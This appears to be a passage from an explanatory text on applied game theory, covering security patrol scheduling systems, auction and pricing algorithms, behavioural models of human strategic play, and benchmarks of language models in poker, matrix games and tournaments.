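A police force needs actual schedules, and coverage probabilities don't always correspond to any. They do if each patrol guards one target at a time, even when different patrols can guard different targets. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this with the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. Suppose a dog team should guard terminal 1 with probability 0.7 and terminal 2 with probability 0.3, while a car patrol should guard terminal 2 with probability 0.6 and terminal 3 with probability 0.4. Three deployments achieve this without ever sending both to the same place:

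| Dog team | Car patrol | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal 1 | Terminal 2 | 0.6 |
| Terminal 1 | Terminal 3 | 0.1 |
| Terminal 2 | Terminal 3 | 0.3 |

The conversion can fail when one patrol covers several targets in a trip. For example, suppose six sites are split into two groups of three, and each of three patrols can visit any two sites in the same group. If each of the six possible pairs gets a patrol with probability 1/2, every site appears to have coverage 1. But three patrols can reach at most five sites, because at least two of them must be in the same group, where any two pairs share a site.

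Korzhyk and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for identical patrols that each cover two targets. Air marshals also cover two targets, a flight out and a flight back, but they start from different places, so their possible trips differ. This makes the problem NP-hard, even if the game is zero-sum. In tests on realistic data, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that simple heuristics still produced schedules close to the optimal probabilities.

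### Airports, flights and ports

*ARMOR* (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) began scheduling road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, as Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) report in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. Airport security experts supplied the payoffs. Before ARMOR, police placed checkpoints in a repeating sequence, so a patient observer could predict the next one.

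Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, calculated that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule would protect the airport better than six assigned uniformly at random. The calculation assumes that attackers have the payoffs in the model and respond optimally, so it can't test those assumptions. Field evidence includes seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints that found firearms in January 2009 alone. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, also report that gun and drug seizures rose significantly after ARMOR was introduced. But a larger budget also let police run several checkpoints a day instead of one, which could have raised seizures even without ARMOR.

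The Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a related system, IRIS, in October 2009 to assign marshals to some of the roughly 29,000 flights that US airlines operated each day. Perrault and colleagues say that the Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful, but give no figures.

The Coast Guard started using its *PROTECT* system in Boston in April 2011, and patrols from before and after the change have been compared. Earlier patrols had bunched on one day of the week and thinned out on another, and the more important areas didn't consistently get more visits. Both patterns disappeared under PROTECT. A Coast Guard team that played the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported illicit activity in the port where they had documented none before. The number of boats and crews did not change, but crews also received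 better guidance on how to patrol, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the schedules.

Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reported that all these systems were still in use, with PROTECT in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston. It also reported that ARMOR had moved to a company run by former students of Milind Tambe, who led the research. Perrault and colleagues, including Tambe, wrote that Los Angeles police used ARMOR for ten years and that IRIS was still deployed in January 2020. These accounts are too old to show whether any of the systems is running in 2026.

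### What security records can't settle

Attacks on airports are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that a patrol schedule works. If an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average and a new schedule halves that rate, the chance of a decade without attacks rises only from about 61% to about 78%.

Seizures are more common but ambiguous as a measure. A good schedule catches more people carrying weapons, but it may also persuade some to stay away, which lowers the number of seizures. Nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevented. Taylor and colleagues add that switching the system on and off to create a control group would be impractical at best and possibly unethical, and that police treat much of the relevant data as sensitive.

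The payoffs are also guesses. In the two-terminal example, suppose the defender guards A 67% of the time, but the attacker would gain 40, not 30, from hitting it unguarded. He would attack A, and the defender's average payoff would fall from −1.7 to −3.25. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that changing the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. When they quadrupled the defender's loss from successful attacks, ARMOR's schedules barely changed, but this tested only one kind of error.

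Taylor and colleagues, who helped build ARMOR, argue that it should be compared with the schedules it replaced. People are bad at randomising, and the software is cheap and saves their time. It is also designed for attackers who can study the schedule, so publicity doesn't undermine it. Police could override its recommendations but didn't, and outside security experts judged ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. In laboratory games, its schedules did better than uniform randomisation against volunteers playing the attacker.

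This is a reasonable case for replacing a predictable rotation, but a much weaker one for choosing the computed equilibrium over another unpredictable schedule that favours important targets. Expert reviewers can tell that a schedule is hard to predict, but not whether 67% coverage is better than 60%.

### Fare inspection and wildlife patrols

Fare evasion happens every day, so patrols against it can be tested properly. The first schedules for inspectors on the Los Angeles rail system failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting officers, who then could not follow the rest of the plan. The researchers replaced the fixed schedules with a model that allows for interruptions. In a 21-day trial in 2013, this system caught significantly more evaders than existing practice did. The trial is the most direct comparison of game-theoretic and ordinary patrols among the deployments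 described here, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the game theory from that of planning for interruptions.

At one point, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres. Poaching is common enough to measure, so *PAWS* (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) can use past patrol records to predict where rangers would find snares. It then plans routes that maximise the expected number found.

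*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes four field tests of the predictions, in Murchison Falls and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Researchers picked areas that rangers had rarely visited, sorted them by predicted risk, and didn't tell the rangers which were which. The table shows in how many of the one-kilometre squares they patrolled the rangers found signs of poaching:

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
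|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Uganda, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Cambodia, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Cambodia, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The differences are statistically significant for Uganda as a whole and for each Cambodian test. The Ugandan result is less clear than it looks, because rangers walked further in each high-risk square. In the first test, they found poaching in 0.08 squares per kilometre walked in high-risk areas and 0.16 in low-risk ones. The Cambodian result is stronger. In the first test there, rangers found nothing in low-risk areas, although they walked 84 km in them, compared with 104 km in high-risk areas.

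These tests support the predictions, but they don't compare PAWS's routes with routes rangers would have planned themselves. The paper's claim that better planning raises detection by 30% is calculated from the model's own predictions. In the first month in Cambodia, rangers removed over 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. However, the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016, and the paper cautions that comparisons with historical averages can mislead. By 2020, developers were adding PAWS to SMART, a patrol-record tool that more than 800 protected areas use.

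### Advertisers who are still learning

Auctions produce far more data than patrols, but bidders' values, like attackers' payoffs, are hidden. Economists usually infer these values by assuming that bidders are in equilibrium, so that each bid is a best reply. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that each bidder has low regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned the bidder much more over time. Low regret can be checked for any candidate value, because the auction's rules and the other bids determine what each fixed bid would have earned.

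Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks in a week for \$100. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for \$150, and a lower one 80 clicks for \$70. If she has no regret, the extra 20 clicks weren't worth \$50 to her, so a click is worth at most \$2.50. Giving up 20 clicks to save \$30 wasn't worthwhile either, so a click is worth at least \$1.50. In general, a value $v$ per click is consistent with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for every alternative bid $b'$,

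$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta P$ and $\Delta C$ are the changes in clicks and cost.

Now suppose the higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for \$120. For the bidder to have no regret, a click would have to be worth at least \$1.50 and at most \$1, which is impossible. The smallest possible regret is \$5, which occurs when a click is worth \$1.25.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from the search engine Bing, covering nine advertising accounts that changed their bids often, probably with software. In each account, almost 30% of the listings (an ad paired with a search term) were consistent with almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values.

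These results suggest that an equilibrium model would have been wrong for most of these listings. The 60% figure is less certain, because the method picks the value that makes each bidder look as successful as possible, and nobody could check these estimates against the true values. The study also assumes that a click's value stays the same all week. The nine accounts came from one industry and were chosen because they changed bids often, so they may not be typical of advertisers.

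### Algorithms that raise prices

Low regret benefits the advertiser who achieves it but doesn't guarantee a competitive market. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has traditionally looked for explicit agreements between sellers, but even simple pricing programs can raise prices without such agreements.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

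In 2024 Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices don't require such threats. Suppose Alice and Bob sell identical widgets that cost nothing to make, and each customer buys the cheaper one if it costs at most \$10. Alice uses a low-regret program. Bob ignores her prices and charges \$4 or \$10 at random, with equal probability. If Alice undercuts \$4, she always sells but earns less than \$4 per customer. If she charges just under \$10, she sells half the time and averages nearly \$5, so her program learns to do that. Customers then pay about \$7 on average, although competition would push the price close to zero.

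Bob has in effect committed first, as the police do, and Alice's program has found the best reply. Bob's regret is large because a fixed price just below Alice's would have won every customer. But her program would have adapted to that price, and the resulting price war would have left him with less than the \$2 per customer he earns now.

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did. This is a much better comparison than most security evaluations have, because thousands of stations adopted at different times or not at all. But the researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed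 them, and may have misclassified some stations.

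## How people and language models play small games

Advertisers and petrol stations have time to learn, and outsiders don't know their exact payoffs. In a laboratory, researchers choose the payoffs, so they can check whether people play an equilibrium the first time they see a game.

In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tried this game on volunteers, with payoffs in cents and Alice choosing the row:

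| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Alice plays each row half the time, which makes Bob indifferent, and Bob plays Left one time in eight, which makes Alice indifferent. Alice's prize of 320 affects only Bob's probabilities. If the prize were 80, Bob should play Left half the time, but Alice should still play each row half the time.

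When the prize was 80, the volunteers played close to equilibrium, as 48% of the Alices chose Top and 48% of the Bobs chose Left. When the prize was 320, 16% of the Bobs chose Left, near the predicted 12.5%, but 96% of the Alices chose Top. Top was the better choice against those Bobs, averaging 85 cents to Bottom's 74.

### Two ways to model imperfect players

*Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often. In the usual *logit* version, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

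$$\sigma_i(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a,\sigma_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u_i(b,\sigma_{-i})}}.$$

Each player follows this formula, given that the others do too. At $\lambda = 0$ players choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they approach a Nash equilibrium. Cicero's planning rule has the same exponential form, weighted by how people tend to play. The Coast Guard's PROTECT scheduling system is designed for an attacker who makes errors of this kind.

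With $\lambda = 0.05$ in the game above, Alice plays Top 82% of the time and Bob plays Left 22% of the time. At these frequencies, Top earns Alice about 30 cents more than Bottom, and $e^{0.05 \times 30}$ is about 4.5, so she favours Top by 4.5 to 1. Right earns Bob about 25 cents more than Left, so he favours Right by about 3.6 to 1.

*Level-k* models instead assume that people reason only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level best responds to the level just below. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a Poisson distribution for the levels, with an average of about 1.5 steps.

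With that average, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. Every Alice above level 0 picks Top, as do half of those at level 0, so 89% of Alices pick Top. A level-1 Bob expects 60 cents from either column, so he picks at random, as level-0 Bobs do. Higher-level Bobs pick Right, so 28% of all Bobs pick Left.

| | Alice plays Top | Bob plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
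| Quantal response, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 82% | 22% |
| Level 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Level 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Volunteers | 96% | 16% |

Both behavioural models explain why a bigger prize draws Alice to Top. But they have adjustable parameters, so a model fitted to one game may predict the next one badly.

### Predicting choices in new games

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared the models on 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices from ten published experiments. It fitted each model's parameters to nine tenths of the games and scored the model by the probability it gave to people's choices in the remaining games.

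In 82% of the games, someone chose an action that has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium predictions could not be scored without modification. The researchers therefore assumed that players choose at random some of the time. Where a game had several equilibria, they also computed the score of the one that fitted the test data best. Even with this unfair advantage, Nash equilibrium did significantly worse than the best behavioural model on six of the ten experiments and on the pooled data.

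The best model overall was *quantal level-k*, in which players think a limited number of steps and also make logit errors. Models with only one of these features did well on some experiments and badly on others, which suggests that people's limited reasoning and their errors are separate.

The fitted cognitive hierarchy averaged only 0.51 to 0.59 steps, about a third of the recommended 1.5. In Goeree and Holt's game, an average of 0.55 gives 71% Top and 45% Left, much further from what the volunteers did. Parameters that fit many games well on average can still fit a particular game poorly.

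Wright and Leyton-Brown left out one experiment whose games had 200 to 800 actions per player, because calculating average payoffs took too long. They suggested compact representations as a possible remedy.

#### A study of 2,416 games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues describe a much larger experiment. They generated 1,208 games with two actions per player and whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50, or 2,416 games if each player's side is counted separately. In December 2023, 4,673 Americans recruited online each played 20 of them, for a total of 93,460 choices. They faced a new opponent every time and saw no results until the end. Each earned \$2 plus a bonus of up to 50 cents.

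The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each row, and measured other models against it. A model's *completeness* is its improvement over random guessing divided by the network's.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with logit errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about the opponent's errors | 86% |
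| The same, with error rates that vary by game | 96% |
| The same, with a mixture of levels that also varies | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% |

In Zhu, Peterson and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the paper, quantal response equilibrium alone scored about 77%, and the Nash prediction had nearly twice the squared error of random guessing. A Nash prediction can have a larger squared error than random guessing even when the equilibrium picks the more popular action. If 70% of people choose A and the equilibrium says that everyone will, the prediction is off by 30 percentage points, while a guess of 50% is off by only 20. The Nash score in the table measures how well the predictions track differences between games, rather than their squared error.

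Most of the gain from 86% to 96% came from letting people's own error rate depend on the game. People chose less accurately when the payoffs were very unequal between the players, or when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. They chose more accurately when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. People took longer and were less sure of their answers in games that scored higher on the index, though both correlations were below 0.25.

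The study covers only first attempts, so it can't show whether people approach equilibrium with practice. It also excluded games in which every equilibrium requires randomising, such as Goeree and Holt's, so the scores provide little evidence about bluffing.

A good fit doesn't prove that people reason in steps. GameNet, a leading neural model of human play, learns a very complicated rule for level-0 players, and a flexible enough rule could represent reasoning about the opponent, which level-0 players are supposed to lack. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a level-0 network that cannot represent such reasoning.

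### Language models in unfamiliar games

The training data of language models includes many discussions of Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that answers correctly may be recalling the answer instead of calculating it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding solved examples to the prompt lowered success on two-by-two games from 34% to 10%, perhaps because the model copied the pattern of the examples instead of calculating. The study used a model that the researchers could retrain, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

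Newer models do far better on games they cannot have memorised. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates two-player card games with betting, each with its own rules. In one, players peek at each other's cards between betting rounds, and a King lowers the value of a hand. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came next, and the much older Llama 3.3 was far behind.

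The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra's individual decisions were best replies to the equilibrium 99.1% of the time. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so these figures come mainly from easier ones.

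A player can choose best replies to an opponent's equilibrium strategy without playing an equilibrium strategy themselves. In Kuhn poker, if Bob has the Queen and an optimal Alice bets, calling and folding are equally good for him, so always folding the Queen is a best reply. But if Alice notices, she can bet with the Jack every time and gain an extra 1/6 per hand.

Language models usually don't randomise as an equilibrium requires, and the strongest ones almost always give the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this in the best models. That estimate assumes equilibrium play at every other decision, so the total gain could be larger.

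A player can work out a game's equilibrium correctly and still lose chips, as happened in one three-card game. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both found the equilibrium, in which a player with the Jack bluffs 9 times in 13 and a player with the Queen is indifferent between calling and folding. In the tournament, however, players who bet almost always held the King. GPT-5.4 folded the Queen, which was right against opponents who never bluffed. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3, which called every time, and lost six chips per bluff.

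#### New rules and known opponents

The ranking of models changed little on new games. Strengths estimated from the original 50 games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with results on ten fresh ones. The researchers also built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation, and the pooled correlation was 0.95. After they corrected wording errors in some rulebooks, replaying those games moved no model by more than one place. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on memorised games. It doesn't show that the models negotiate near equilibrium, because the exact equilibria covered only betting games.

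The models could also exploit an opponent when they knew its strategy. The researchers had language models write complete strategy programs, then showed some players the opponent's program, which raised winnings by 0.72 chips per game on average. On five solved games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned essentially as much as a perfect best response when they saw the program. Without it, GPT-5.4 covered 81% of the distance from the worst possible response to the best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 71%. Each match was a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, so the models had little chance to learn an opponent's habits.

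### Tournaments in poker, bargaining and Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker tournament held on Kaggle's platform of the same name. The players were ten leading models of February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each pair played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, for 900,000 in total, and played every deal twice, with the cards swapped. Within each block of 100 hands, the models saw the full history, including both players' cards after every hand.

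The instructions told the models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent. The tournament therefore tests how well models follow this approach but not whether they would choose it unprompted. It also measures winnings against other language models, which may all share a weakness.

In the Arena's version of Werewolf, a social-deduction game, two of eight players are secretly werewolves. Each night they pick a victim, and each day everyone debates and votes to eliminate a suspect. One villager can investigate other players and another can protect them. The models played about 31,000 games. A model's win rate depends on its teammates and its role, so the researchers estimated its skill in each role separately. Nobody has computed an equilibrium for open conversation, so these ratings are also relative.

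*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the Arena to ten games, including bargaining, poker and a team word game. Only two of these, checkers and Four in a Row, have complete solutions. The system gives each model a strength $\gamma$ and estimates that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. It stops scheduling matches between two models once their order is clear, which cut the number of matches by about 62%. A single strength number can't represent models that beat each other in a circle, while the equilibrium-based ratings described earlier can.

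### Adding a solver, or training on games

Full-scale poker is harder for language models than small generated games. According to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), models can produce fluent, accurate poker commentary and still get the frequencies of their bets and bluffs wrong. The paper's remedy is to train models on written explanations of a solver's numbers. The solver's strategies deviate from an equilibrium by at most 0.3% of the pot, and the data cover more than 250 million decision points.

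Another approach lets the model use a solver while it plays. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), the model sends the solver its cards, the shared cards and its legal moves, and gets back equilibrium actions, the chances of winning and the hands each player might hold. The solver does the calculation, so the model mainly has to describe the situation correctly and follow the answer. If the answer is to call one time in three, the model also needs a way to randomise.

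In *PokerSkill* (2026), ordinary code computes exact facts about the hand and selects written advice that fits them, and the language model then chooses the move. The paper reports expert-level play in full no-limit hold'em without a solver or extra training.

*Equilibrium Residuals* compared two ways of training a model on matrix games. One showed the model a solver's answers, and the other only rewarded it for low exploitability, without ever showing it an equilibrium. The test games were three-by-three games enlarged to twelve-by-twelve with actions that players can rule out one after another. The model trained on answers solved 95% of these, and the model trained on rewards solved 90% in a single run. Both failed when the extra actions had random payoffs. They had learned to discard bad actions and solve the remaining game, but not to solve large games in general.

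*GIFT* (2026) trains models on games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with transformed payoffs and reworded instructions. This is meant to make models attend to how the payoffs compare rather than to particular numbers.

### If people don't play equilibria, what are they for?

Reinhard Selten, who shared a Nobel prize with Nash, concluded that "game theory is for proving theorems, not for playing games". Laboratory results support him for players' first attempts at a game. The usual reply is that an equilibrium is advice or a guarantee, and doesn't have to describe how anyone actually plays.

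That reply is weak for Goeree and Holt's game. Against the actual Bobs, Alice would have averaged 79 cents with her equilibrium strategy and 85 cents by always playing Top. The equilibrium strategy also doesn't protect her, because her average could fall to 60 cents, while playing Top one time in eight guarantees an average of at least 75. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff on average, but this game isn't zero-sum.

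The case for equilibrium play is much stronger in two-player zero-sum games, although such play may miss profits against a weak opponent. Trying to exploit the opponent is also risky. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. The poker experiments in *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) show both problems. The equilibrium strategy gained nothing from one type of weak opponent, while a standard low-regret algorithm lost money to an opponent who played the equilibrium strategy in 95% of rounds and at random in the rest. A third algorithm, which limits its losses while it learns, never did worse than equilibrium play and won steadily against the opponent who mixed equilibrium and random play.

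A strategy designed to exploit human errors can itself be exploited, even when it relies on a realistic model of those errors. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) tested strategies designed to beat opponents who make logit errors. In zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategy against such an opponent was highly exploitable by a fully rational one. A more cautious method, which limits how far it adapts to the opponent's errors, was significantly less exploitable.
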